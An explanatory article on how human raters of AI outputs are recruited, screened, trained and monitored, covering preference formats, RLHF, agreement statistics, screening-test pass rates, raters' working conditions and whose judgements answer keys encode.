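# Qualifying Human Raters of AI Outputs Through Narrow Screening Tests

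## What raters of AI outputs do, and why they are screened

A rater is a person who scores, compares or checks the output of an AI system. Companies and research groups hire dozens or thousands of raters, and many require applicants to pass a screening test before doing any rating that counts. The test is a short set of tasks marked against an answer key.

Raters often compare answers from two AI models to the same user question. Suppose the question is "Who won the Euro 2024". According to the first answer, Spain won the football tournament on 13 July in Munich. According to the second, England won it on 14 July in Berlin. Spain won on 14 July in Berlin, so the first answer has two errors and the second has one. The rater should still pick the first, because the user asked who won, and then explain the choice in a sentence or two.

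Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used this example in their instructions to raters. They collected preference data (records of which of two or more outputs raters preferred) for the chip maker NVIDIA. For each pair of answers, raters chose one of six verdicts, from the first being "much better" to the second being "much better", or declared neither valid. Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Three to five of them judged each pair, and the published collection contains 40,476 pairs.

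### Four ways of asking for a judgement

Pairwise choice, the format of the football example, may or may not allow ties. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants could mark two answers "about the same". In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters comparing long research reports had to choose one, because pilot studies had suggested that a tie option would make borderline pairs the noisiest part of the data.

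A rater using a numerical scale judges one output at a time. In an early project on training models with human preferences, OpenAI researchers had 15 raters score summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, factual accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, reanalysed the scores and found that some raters were consistently harsher than others, while one tended to stay in the middle of the scale. Asking raters to choose the better of two outputs removes the effect of harshness, since a harsh rater is harsh to both, but it doesn't show how good either output is.

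A rubric splits quality into separate statements, and the rater decides whether each one is true. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in AI models, six people read model responses and marked whether each contained a specified violation. Rubric items can also have weights. In the research-report project, the rubric for a report on common network failures gives 5 points for covering several types of failure and 4 for explaining causes and symptoms, and subtracts 2 for technical errors.

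Error marking is the most detailed format, and translation researchers use it heavily. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, studied two versions. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the rater highlights each faulty stretch of text and gives it a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for punctuation. Under Error Span Annotation, the rater records only the severity and then enters an overall score directly. The detail comes at a cost in consistency. When Almaghout and colleagues counted two marks as matching if they shared even one character, human raters reached an F1 of only 0.51. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of one rater's marks that the other also made with the share the other way round.)

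### What the ratings are for

The best-known use of raters' judgements is in training models. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in four steps. First, raters rank a model's outputs. Second, the developer merges the judgements of raters who judged the same output. Third, the developer uses the merged judgements to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. Finally, the developer adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

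Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, which assumes that each answer has a hidden strength, r, and that only the difference in strength matters:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two equally strong answers each win half the time. An answer one point stronger wins about 73% of the time, and an answer two points stronger wins about 88%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes training the reward model as finding the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train on the choices without a separate reward model, but they depend on the raters just as much. Raters' random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but their shared habits do not. If most raters favour the longer answer whatever its content, longer answers get higher scores,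 and the finished model will probably give needlessly long answers.

Some of this training does not rely on human judgement. In mathematics and coding, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a program can compare an answer with a known solution, and for open-ended tasks developers increasingly have another model score the output against a rubric. People matter most where no program can check the output. Wang and colleagues give the example of a request for an engaging story, whose pace and plot cannot be compared with a known answer.

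Researchers also use ratings to measure models. The news summaries came from 19 sources, including several trained models and the human-written originals, and researchers ranked the sources by their scores. The choice of raters affected that ranking. After Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish adjusted for how harshly raters scored and how they used the scale, two models trained on human feedback ranked above all the other sources, including the human-written summaries, though neither had led on the raw averages.

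Third, researchers use human ratings to check automated judges, which are language models that do a rater's job. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge agreed with individual raters in 86.7% of comparisons, close to the 88.9% rate at which raters agreed with each other. In the chatbot-memory study, a judge picked the answer that users clearly preferred only 59.6% of the time. Both studies use human ratings as the standard, so faulty ratings would also make the evaluation of the judge faulty.

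### Screening, training and monitoring

Screening happens before the work starts and determines whether a person is admitted. Training is meant to change how people rate, through guidelines, practice and feedback. Monitoring happens during the production task, the rating work a person does after admission, and usually consists of hidden check items, comparisons between raters or spot reviews. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. They list screening, training and monitoring as separate decisions, each of which can damage the data in its own way.

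Real projects mix screening with training and monitoring. The raters of research reports first judged 20 practice pairs and had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 80%, then had a debrief with a lead rater. The researchers describe the exercise as a way to align how people understood the criteria, so it was training as much as a test. During production, check pairs made up 5% of each batch, and anyone who fell below 80% on them stopped work for retraining. The check pairs came from the same calibration set, so raters may have already seen and discussed them, in which case a good score would partly reflect memory.

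Developers rely heavily on a test at the start mostly because quality is hard to establish later. Harvey and colleagues point out that if a true answer existed for every item, nobody would need raters. A developer who receives 40,000 finished judgements can therefore mark only the small share for which someone has separately worked out an answer. Having a second person check the rest costs about as much as rating them again, and a single pair of research reports takes 10 to 15 minutes to read. With a screening test, the developer settles the answers to 20 items once and can then mark every applicant at almost no cost, before paying for production work and before any poor judgement reaches the training data.

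Screening can also benefit raters, since rejecting their work after they have done it can be unfair. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to widespread disagreement by rejecting many raters' work and refusing to pay for it. Disagreement on that scale more often points to unclear instructions or to items that nobody could have judged from the information given.

### Repeatable, and right

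The reliability and validity of a rating are easy to confuse. A rating is reliable if the same thing, judged again, gets the same rating, and valid if it measures what it should. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable, but its readings are wrong.

The most direct check of reliability is to ask the same person twice. In the chatbot-memory study, ten participants returned after three days and compared the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better", not far above the 50% expected by chance. The sample is small, but about a third of the choices changed even though participants were judging answers to their own questions, which nobody could be better qualified to do.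 Such checks are rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported one.

Researchers far more often measure agreement, which is how often different raters give the same judgement. Agreement is easier to measure because it needs no answer key, but it doesn't prove correctness, which is how well a rater's judgements match the best available standard for the production task. In the football question, two hurried raters might check the date and the city, find that the second answer has both right, and choose it. They would agree perfectly, but their choice would train the model to say, wrongly, that England won. Harvey and colleagues warn that raters can agree because they share a misreading of the instructions or a bad assumption, and that their agreement will look like quality.

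Low agreement can also mean that a question has no single right answer. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three sets of ratings that software researchers had used to check automated judges. In one set, six people had scored short descriptions of code changes from 0 to 4, and their scores differed by two or more points on nearly half of the descriptions. Researchers usually treat the middle score as the truth. He and colleagues call this the "ground-truth illusion" because several scores may be defensible on a disputed item. Coyne adds that when raters are meant to represent the varied preferences of a population, a developer has no reason to expect much agreement. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue that using agreement to decide which educational data to accept gets in the way of more valid labels.

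### Correcting agreement for chance

Raw agreement has a simpler flaw too. Two people who choose at random will sometimes coincide. The usual correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than luck would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers, agree on 80, and each choose answer A 70 times. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have picked A on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the pairs and B on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means the raters achieved roughly half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

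If the raters still agree 80% of the time but each chooses A 90 times, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa drops to −0.11. The low kappa is justified, because with those totals the raters agreed on A 80 times and never agreed on B.

Something similar happened in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), where scientists judged whether individual criticisms in peer reviews were correct. On criticisms written by human reviewers, two scientists gave the same verdict 84.7% of the time, yet kappa was 0.12. These figures imply chance agreement of about 83%, which is what results when each scientist accepts about nine criticisms in ten. The scientists may have been right to accept them, but with so few rejections, the data could hardly show whether they would spot the same bad ones. Gwet's AC1, another chance-corrected statistic that handles lopsided verdicts differently, was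 0.81 on the same judgements, so a single coefficient can mislead when reported alone.

Measured agreement also depends on which ratings are included. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 for their collection, using a weighted version that counts large gaps between verdicts more heavily than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three most similar judgements on each pair and dropping pairs on which even those three lay far apart, so it is bound to be higher than the agreement among all the original judgements.

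Krippendorff's alpha is the equivalent of kappa for any number of raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In the collections that He and colleagues examined, alpha ranged from 0.23, for nine students judging how readable some code was, to 0.75, for three raters judging whether a summary covered what the code did. Almaghout and colleagues use 0.667 as the minimum for tentative agreement, and the alpha for their human raters' translation scores was well below it. Kappa and alpha don't compare ratings with the right answers, so a group of raters can score a perfect 1 even if every rating is wrong.

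A large part of a screening test's appeal is that it has right answers, or at least an answer key, but it covers very few items. The NVIDIA collection is built from more than 120,000 judgements about stories, chemistry, computer code and conversations in 13 languages besides English. Matching the key on 16 out of 20 pairs may not show how well an applicant would judge thousands of different ones.

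## How raters are recruited, tested and certified

Candidates usually have to pass several checks, including the short test, before their ratings count. The fullest sequence starts with eligibility filters and checks of identity and credentials, followed by a general assessment, a test for the particular project and a trial batch of work. Candidates are then admitted, though the developer can withdraw admission. Few projects use every stage. A university team hiring crowd workers (people who do short paid tasks through an online marketplace) may rely on a filter and a test, while a firm that supplies lawyers and doctors to AI companies may give more weight to credentials and an interview.

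### Eligibility filters

Much of the research on crowd work uses Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where anyone who posts a task can restrict it to workers who meet certain conditions. The usual condition is an approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that the people who posted them accepted. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) needed careful readers to check multiple-choice questions about long articles, so they opened their screening test only to workers with an approval rate of at least 98% and more than 1,000 accepted tasks.

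In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) set stricter requirements for the raters who checked short stories written by language models. These raters needed the same 98% approval rate but at least 10,000 approved tasks, a location in the United States, and "Masters" status, Amazon's label for workers with strong records. The team also excluded anyone who had previously accepted one of its tasks and left it unfinished.

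A minimum task count is needed alongside the approval rate because a rate based on only a few tasks is weak evidence of either good or bad work. A worker with one rejection in 50 tasks is exactly at the 98% cutoff, and one more rejection would disqualify them. A worker who has done 1,000 tasks can have 20 rejections and still qualify.

Neither number measures rating skill. A worker could have earned a 99% approval rate by copying details from receipts, and a customer who accepts everything unread raises the rate as much as one who checks each answer. The filter takes the developer almost no effort because the platform applies it automatically. It probably removes some people whose earlier customers were unhappy, but it also removes every newcomer, including those who would rate well.

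### Identity and credentials

An identity check establishes that an account belongs to one real person who lives where they claim to. This matters for testing because a score is useful only if the account holder took the test. A credential check covers the person's education and work history, and its outcome usually depends on a CV, a degree or a professional licence.

Pang and colleagues used credentials to find people to write their reading questions. They advertised on the freelance marketplace Upwork and invited teachers, writers and people with degrees in subjects such as English and philosophy. They chose 37 of the 169 applicants for a paid trial task and hired 22, which was 59% of those who did the trial and 13% of those who applied. A pass rate depends heavily on how much selection has already happened. If all 169 applicants had done the same trial, a smaller share would almost certainly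 have passed.

AI companies now pay staffing firms to do much of this selection. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as brokers between AI developers and professionals such as programmers, lawyers, bankers and journalists, at rates that can exceed $150 an hour. Mercor pays around 30,000 people by the hour, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). They include doctors, cooks and osteopaths. The company automates its recruitment.

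Automation can extend to the interview. In *I Work in Hollywood*, the television writer Ruth Fowler describes filling out ten applications, spending 20 unpaid hours on tests of her abilities, and answering questions from an AI recruiter that appeared on her screen as a flickering light. She got her first contract in September 2025. An interview like that might establish that an applicant can talk fluently about screenwriting. It is harder to find out in an interview whether the applicant can tell a good AI-written scene from a mediocre one, so many projects also test applicants on the work itself.

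### General and project-specific tests

A general assessment covers abilities that almost any rating job needs, such as reading closely and writing clearly, while a project-specific test covers the rules and material of one job. Meta used both to select raters for Llama 2, a language model it released in 2023. Touvron and colleagues described the procedure in the accompanying paper. Their account is now several model generations old, but it is still unusually detailed for a large developer.

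Candidates first took a 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. They needed 90% on the first part to continue to the other two, and an average of 4 on those to pass. The second test had 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, plus two written exercises. To pass, candidates needed 80% agreement with Meta's criteria and 4 out of 5 for the writing. The third test had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers to prompts. Members of Meta's team had answered the same questions, and candidates had to agree with the team's preferences on more than 26 to pass. Finally, candidates wrote responses to at least six of 18 prompts, and Meta's staff judged whether the writing was ready for production.

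The first test measures language skills, and the third measures how closely a candidate's preferences match those of Meta's staff. A careful reader who liked shorter answers than the staff did might pass the first and fail the third. Touvron and colleagues did not report how many people passed each stage.

Google's test for search quality raters depends more on knowledge of a rulebook. They must pass an exam on a handbook of well over 100 pages. Google publishes the handbook but not the exam. Kirn Gill II, who does this work for the contractor Telus, described the job in *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Gill sees the results of two versions of the search algorithm side by side and ranks them by how well they meet the user's needs and by the quality of the pages. The handbook defines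 both criteria at length, so candidates who know a lot about the web but apply their own definition of a good page could do badly.

Some rating jobs are hard to test with fixed answers. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, from internal documents, that OpenAI's contractors on one current project read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. A program can mark the ratings against an answer key, but the summaries and critiques need a human reader, or a model already checked against human readers, which makes testing hundreds of applicants slower and more expensive. Meta used written exercises despite the extra expense.

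### Three custom tests and their pass rates

Academic teams tend to write their own short tests and describe them fully. Pang and colleagues gave candidates a passage of about 3,000 words and ten multiple-choice questions, two of them deliberately ambiguous, and asked whether each question was clear and answerable. After the test, they found that another question was accidentally ambiguous, so they ignored it.

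To pass, a candidate had to answer at least six of the seven remaining clear questions correctly (or seven of eight where the team still counted eight), spot at least one of the two deliberately ambiguous questions, and recognise at least half of the clear questions as clear. The last condition stopped people from passing by calling everything ambiguous. Someone choosing at random among four options would get six of seven right only about once in 750 attempts, so the first condition alone was enough to keep out people who were just clicking through.

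Gu and colleagues tested candidates with five AI-written stories of uneven quality. In each story, a character doesn't know an important fact, for example that a sealed can of crisps has gone mouldy. Candidates judged whether the fact was unusual, whether the character would really fail to notice it, and whether one suggested next action fitted someone who knew the fact and another fitted someone who didn't. Five of the researchers answered separately and then agreed on which answers were acceptable. To qualify, a candidate had to give acceptable answers on all five stories.

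An all-or-nothing rule is hard even on fairly good candidates. Someone who gives acceptable answers on 80% of such stories has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of passing all five, assuming results on the stories are independent.

A third team was training a model to express how confident it was in its claims. Its raters read a model's paragraph answering a trivia question, judged how confidently the paragraph stated its main answer, and compared that answer with the correct one. The first round of testing used one trivia question and three AI-written paragraphs, which the researchers chose because the correct ratings were unambiguous.

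| Study | What candidates had to do | Candidates | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Read a long passage, answer ten questions and judge their clarity | 148 | 45 | 30% |
| Gu and colleagues | Give acceptable answers on all of five AI-written stories | 100 | 19 | 19% |
| Model-confidence study, first round | Interpret three AI-written paragraphs about one trivia question | 117 | 32 | 27% |

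The lowest pass rate in the table doesn't necessarily indicate the best raters, because the candidates had passed different filters, the tests varied in length, and one required a perfect score. A badly written test with a mistaken answer key would also fail most people. The table does show that a good record on the platform often isn't enough to pass a test of the actual task. Pang and colleagues restricted their test to people with 98% approval, and 70% of them failed.

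Staffing firms rarely tell the public what the pass mark is on their tests, what share of applicants fail, who wrote the answer key, or whether high scorers went on to rate better. A developer who buys ratings from them may get more information under contract, but most of what the public knows about the tests comes from people who took them.

### Trial batches and admission

Some developers treat the first production tasks as one more stage of selection. Pang and colleagues gave their first group of question writers an average of six passages in the first batch, 14 in the second and 30 in the third, with detailed feedback between batches. Starting small limited the damage an unsuitable writer could do. The team dropped one writer for poor quality after the first batch and another after the second.

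The advantage of a trial batch over a test is that it uses real items, including dull ones, confusing ones and ones nobody anticipated when writing the guidelines. But before using the batch to judge raters, someone has to establish the right answers or read the raters' work closely. The 20 practice pairs in the research-report project were a compromise, since they resembled the real work but had answers settled in advance.

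Raters can be selected by pass mark or by rank. Pang and colleagues invited everyone who passed. In the model-confidence study, the 32 people who passed the first round took a second test of about an hour, and the researchers chose the 15 with the best results. With a pass mark, it is uncertain how many raters will qualify. Ranking fills exactly the number of places available, but whether a candidate is admitted then depends on who else applied, and some of those admitted may be weak if all the candidates were.

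Passing a screening test may also qualify raters for work that the test did not cover. The 45 people who passed the reading test for *QuALITY* became eligible for two jobs. One closely resembled the test, with a full article to read and no time limit. In the other, they had 45 seconds to find an answer by skimming or searching the text. Their accuracy on the timed questions rose from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, which Pang and colleagues attribute to better search strategies. The screening test did not measure that skill, and many raters seem to have learned it on the job.

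### Removal and retesting

Admission is often provisional. Pang and colleagues removed anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% in any round of the untimed work. For the timed work, where they expected many wrong answers, they hid one easy question in every ten and removed anyone who got fewer than half of the easy questions right in a round. Two people fell below that threshold, and both had also scored below 75% on the untimed task.

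The model-confidence researchers stopped working with five of their 15 raters and discarded their ratings because the raters' agreement with an AI model's judgements fell below a kappa of 0.40 during production. All five had performed perfectly on the hour-long test. That test used only clear examples, while the production task also included ambiguous ones, which might explain part of the drop. The raters' carelessness or the AI model's mistakes might also have contributed.

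Commercial platforms can judge raters on speed as well as quality. A rater who wrote about the work for The Spinoff recalled having up to three hours for some tasks, including time to find a suitable image. The company tracked quality and speed and threatened to remove people whose figures fell too low. A supervisor told the rater that the quality was high but the company was unhappy with the pace, and the rater never got a proper explanation of how it measured time. Rules like these retain raters who are both acceptable and quick, so if careful checking takes longer, they could push out some of the most accurate people.

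Some employers also test their current raters. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, had given its "AI tutors" tests in subjects such as coding, finance and medicine to sort them into specialist roles. Shortly afterwards, xAI dismissed about 500 of them, roughly a third of the team. The tutors had been rating and writing for Grok for some time, so xAI presumably had a record of their work. The tests therefore make more sense as a way to find out who could take on specialist work they had never done than as a way to identify the best current raters.

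Freelancers often have to test again for each new project. Four platforms hired and fired Fowler on seven projects between February and April 2026, according to an excerpt from her account (Longreads, 2026). Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible when projects change. A project can end because the client has enough data, regardless of how well the rater performed. But a rater who moves through seven projects in three months may face seven sets of guidelines, and passing one test does not show that the rater knows the next set.

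*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced in September, suggests that many raters start tasks unprepared. Of the 160 data workers who responded to its survey, 87% said their employers regularly gave them tasks for which they lacked adequate training. The organisers recruited respondents through social media and worker networks after a pilot with union members, so people with grievances may be overrepresented. Respondents included content moderators and other data workers as well as raters. Even if the true figure were half as high, many people would be doing work that no test or training had prepared them for.

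### What the process costs candidates

Someone has to pay for the time candidates spend on tests. Pang and colleagues paid $5 to everyone who completed their test and another $5 to those who passed. These payments came to $965, or about $21 for each of the 45 people admitted, before platform fees. They also paid each candidate writer $30 for a trial they estimated would take two hours, whether or not the person got the job. These sums are small for a dataset of several thousand questions that cost over $9 each.

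When a test is unpaid, all candidates give their time for free, including those who fail. At the pass rate in *SimpleToM*, four people would be turned away for every one admitted, so an unpaid hour-long test would take more than five hours of candidates' time for each new rater. Fowler's 20 unpaid hours would have been worth $300 at $15 an hour, the median wage in the survey of American data workers. An applicant with savings can treat unpaid hours as an investment in a job that might pay $150 an hour. People who need money this week may have to drop out, so the developer selects partly for people who can wait for income.

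Approval-rate filters place a less visible burden on workers. In *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, Kummerfeld (2021) pointed out that newcomers can reach the required number of tasks only by doing tasks that don't have this requirement, many of which pay badly. From workers' discussions and the advice given to researchers, Kummerfeld estimated that qualifying for better tasks takes about two and a quarter months of full-time, poorly paid work. A researcher can therefore pay fairly for every task in a study and still rely on workers who had to qualify by doing months of poorly paid work for other people.

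Raters may be paid less, or nothing, while they learn a project's rules. Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, has advertised work in the United Kingdom below the minimum wage of £12.21 an hour, with a note that even lower rates may apply during onboarding. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that the lower rate can be zero. The sociologist Milagros Miceli told the organisation that outsourcing companies have long presented such training as a qualification that benefits the worker. In Miceli's view, most of what people learn this way is useless outside the project. A rater who has mastered one client's definition of a helpful answer may have to start again with the next client.

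Some unpaid testing may be reasonable. Employers in many fields expect applicants to give up an afternoon for an interview, and a platform that paid every applicant would attract people who wanted only the fee. Pang and colleagues dealt with this problem by holding back half of the payment until a candidate passed. The comparison with job interviews is weaker when the test takes many hours, leads to a few weeks of work, and has to be repeated for the next project.

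Candidates can't learn from a rejection that comes without an explanation. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, data workers often don't know whether a person or an AI system assesses their work, and they have very few rights of appeal. In reporting for The Verge, excerpted on Longreads, Josh Dzieza found that keeping the work depends partly on meeting productivity measures that each platform sets differently and doesn't explain.

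Platforms have a practical reason for some of this secrecy, since the answer key would soon circulate online if they told every failed candidate which items they got wrong. They could still give a score, name the area of weakness or have a person review disputed cases without revealing individual answers. Appeals would also help the developer, because a question that many strong candidates dispute may have a wrong answer in the key. Pang and colleagues found one faulty question in a test of only ten, even though they had written or reviewed every question.

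### What published papers report

Readers of AI research often can't tell whether raters passed any test. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,603 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2025, which contained 2,667 separate tasks for human raters and other annotators. They extracted the details with an AI model that they had first tested on 41 other papers. In that test, the model matched agreed human readings about as well as individual people matched each other.

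Authors usually said where they had found their raters (90.4% of tasks) and how much expertise they had (86.5%). They reported training much less often, for 18.7% of tasks, although the share rose from 12.9% in 2018–2021 to 21.0% in 2022–2025. The definition of training was broad and included trial tasks, calibration sessions and previous experience with the rating software.

The prevalence of screening is harder to measure. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recorded some form of quality screening for 186 tasks in the earlier period and 341 in the later one, while 358 and 476 tasks used crowd workers alone. If nearly all the screened tasks were among those, the share that mentioned screening rose from about half to about 70%. The true figure for the later period is probably somewhat lower, because some of the screened tasks may have mixed crowd workers with other people. The study also counted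 approval-rate filters as screening and did not separate them from custom tests, so the number of tasks with a custom test must be smaller.

Meanwhile, the proportion of tasks that relied on crowd workers fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, and the proportion using people with specialist knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. Like the staffing firms, research teams seem to be moving from anonymous workers with a platform record towards people with credentials. Papers typically report a job title or a degree for these people, but no test result.

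Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that missing information doesn't prove that a team skipped the screening. Still, readers can't judge the results without that information. Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output, where the raters' judgements bear directly on claims about AI, gave less detail about recruitment, training and quality control than papers that used people to build a dataset.

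Even a well-documented study can leave out important details of its screening test. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Haber and colleagues, on detecting online attacks in several languages, as an example of thorough documentation. Haber's team hired 14 people through Upwork, screened them all with example questions and then trained them. They reported the raters' ages, languages and ethnic backgrounds. When three of these raters judged whether a comment contained an attack, all three agreed on only 49.4% of the comments, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.314. The paper describes the screening in half a sentence and gives no pass mark, so a reader can't tell whether agreement was low because the test was too easy or because the comments were hard to judge.

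## Whose judgements the test treats as correct

A screening test measures how closely an applicant's answers match an answer key, so what a pass means depends on where the key came from. Some keys record facts that anyone could look up, but others record the opinions of the project's designers, and an applicant can fail just for disagreeing with them.

### Where answer keys come from

The most reliable answer keys rest on facts that don't depend on the project. Test writers can check a newspaper report to see who won Euro 2024, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. Passing such a test shows that an applicant can find or recognise correct answers of that kind, but it shows little about how they would choose between two accurate answers when one is more useful.

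When a test covers judgements of quality, its designers often write the answer key themselves. They label a small batch of outputs, give the same batch to applicants and count the matches. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes OpenAI selecting raters this way, and Meta's test for Llama 2 was similar. A pass shows that the applicant tends to choose what the designers would choose. If the designers overvalue long answers, applicants who also overvalue them will get the best scores.

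Specialists can also write a key by answering separately and then resolving their disagreements, as the five researchers behind the mouldy-crisps test did. By discussing their answers, they can catch one person's mistakes and find items too unclear to use. But a label described as expert may come from only one person. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, studied 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Each conversation had a "gold" label from a trust and safety expert and a "platinum" label from a diverse group of raters. Where the two labels differ, a developer who uses one as the key is deciding whose view of safety counts.

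Finally, a developer can give the items to many people and treat the most common answer as correct. This works well if people are usually right and make their mistakes independently. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if an item misleads most people, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right only 32% of the time. When the majority is wrong, an applicant who answers correctly loses a mark.

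### Extension, evidence and authority

The right answer key depends on why the developer wants the ratings. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can play. In the first, extension, raters apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. The correct rating is the one the designers would have given, and they can overrule any rating they disagree with.

In the second role, raters supply evidence about something the designers don't control. It may be a fact, such as the safe dose of a medicine, or a community's opinion, such as whether its members find an expression offensive. Designers who disagree with this evidence have a reason to change their minds.

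The third role is authority. Raters in this role are entitled to decide because they represent a wider population, rather like a small legislature, and their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the question has no correct answer. Coyne doesn't think a lone rater has this authority. A group must be random or representative to have it, and the developer probably also has to agree to be bound by its decisions.

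Suppose a chatbot tells a joke about religion. A rater extending the designers' judgement asks whether the company would allow it, one supplying evidence about a community asks whether most people there would be offended, and one with authority asks whether the chatbot should be able to tell it. One person could reasonably answer yes to all three, so a rater who doesn't know which role applies can't know whether to approve the joke.

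| Role | Who is qualified | What a test can use as its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People likely to judge as the designers would | The designers' own labels |
| Evidence about facts | People with the relevant knowledge or skill | Established facts, with agreement between raters as a further check |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative group, or people who know those views well | Neither designers' labels nor agreement between raters |
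| Authority | A random or representative group | Neither designers' labels nor agreement between raters |

For the last two rows, a developer can still screen raters for whether they can read the language and understand the question, because neither ability depends on which answer they prefer. A rater hired for knowing what a community thinks could also take a test with an answer key based on a survey of that community.

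Coyne argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because a developer who picks representatives for agreeing with the designers removes the independence that gave their decision authority. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how the jurors were chosen.

### OpenAI's test of agreement with researchers

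Two papers from the spring of 2022 describe nearly opposite ways of choosing raters. Both concern models that have long been replaced, but they explain their methods in unusual detail.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Because some prompts came from real customers and touched on sensitive subjects, the team wanted raters who would notice potentially harmful content and be sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups.

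They judged candidates on four criteria:

1. Candidates flagged prompts and outputs that could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were violent, sexual or political. The researchers had labelled the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Candidates ranked several model outputs by overall quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own labels.
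3. Candidates wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. Candidates named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. The researchers wanted the team to cover a broad range between them, and for legal reasons they could not hire on demographic criteria.

The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on both the flagging and the rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the writing. These were soft cutoffs, and they made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised results.

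The 75% cutoff for the rankings may have been demanding. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but a member of the research team might well have missed the cutoff if a colleague had written the answer key.

The screened raters agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group from the same suppliers without a screening test, and those raters agreed with one another on 77.3%. Raters evidently didn't need to pass the test to agree this often. Raters can agree and still be wrong, so the result doesn't show that the unscreened group judged better. It is also weak evidence about sensitive material, which made up only about 7% of the prompts used to train the reward model. A test could greatly improve judgements of those prompts and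 hardly change the overall average.

The two groups preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate. The researchers also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The small drop suggests that the models hadn't merely learned the tastes of a few individuals, but it doesn't show how well they would predict the choices of people the screening test would have rejected.

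Coyne classifies this procedure as extension, and Ouyang and colleagues largely say so themselves when they write that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". While collecting training data, they told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, but for the final evaluation they told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A helpful answer to a dangerous request could therefore be the right choice in one phase and wrong in the other, even though nobody's values had changed.

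But the team also wanted raters who could recognise what different groups find offensive, which is evidence about communities. An answer key written by researchers tests this poorly. If the researchers miss an insult aimed at a group they don't know well, a candidate who catches it loses a mark. Coyne calls this kind of conflict "self-defeat", because one part of the procedure undermines the purpose of another.

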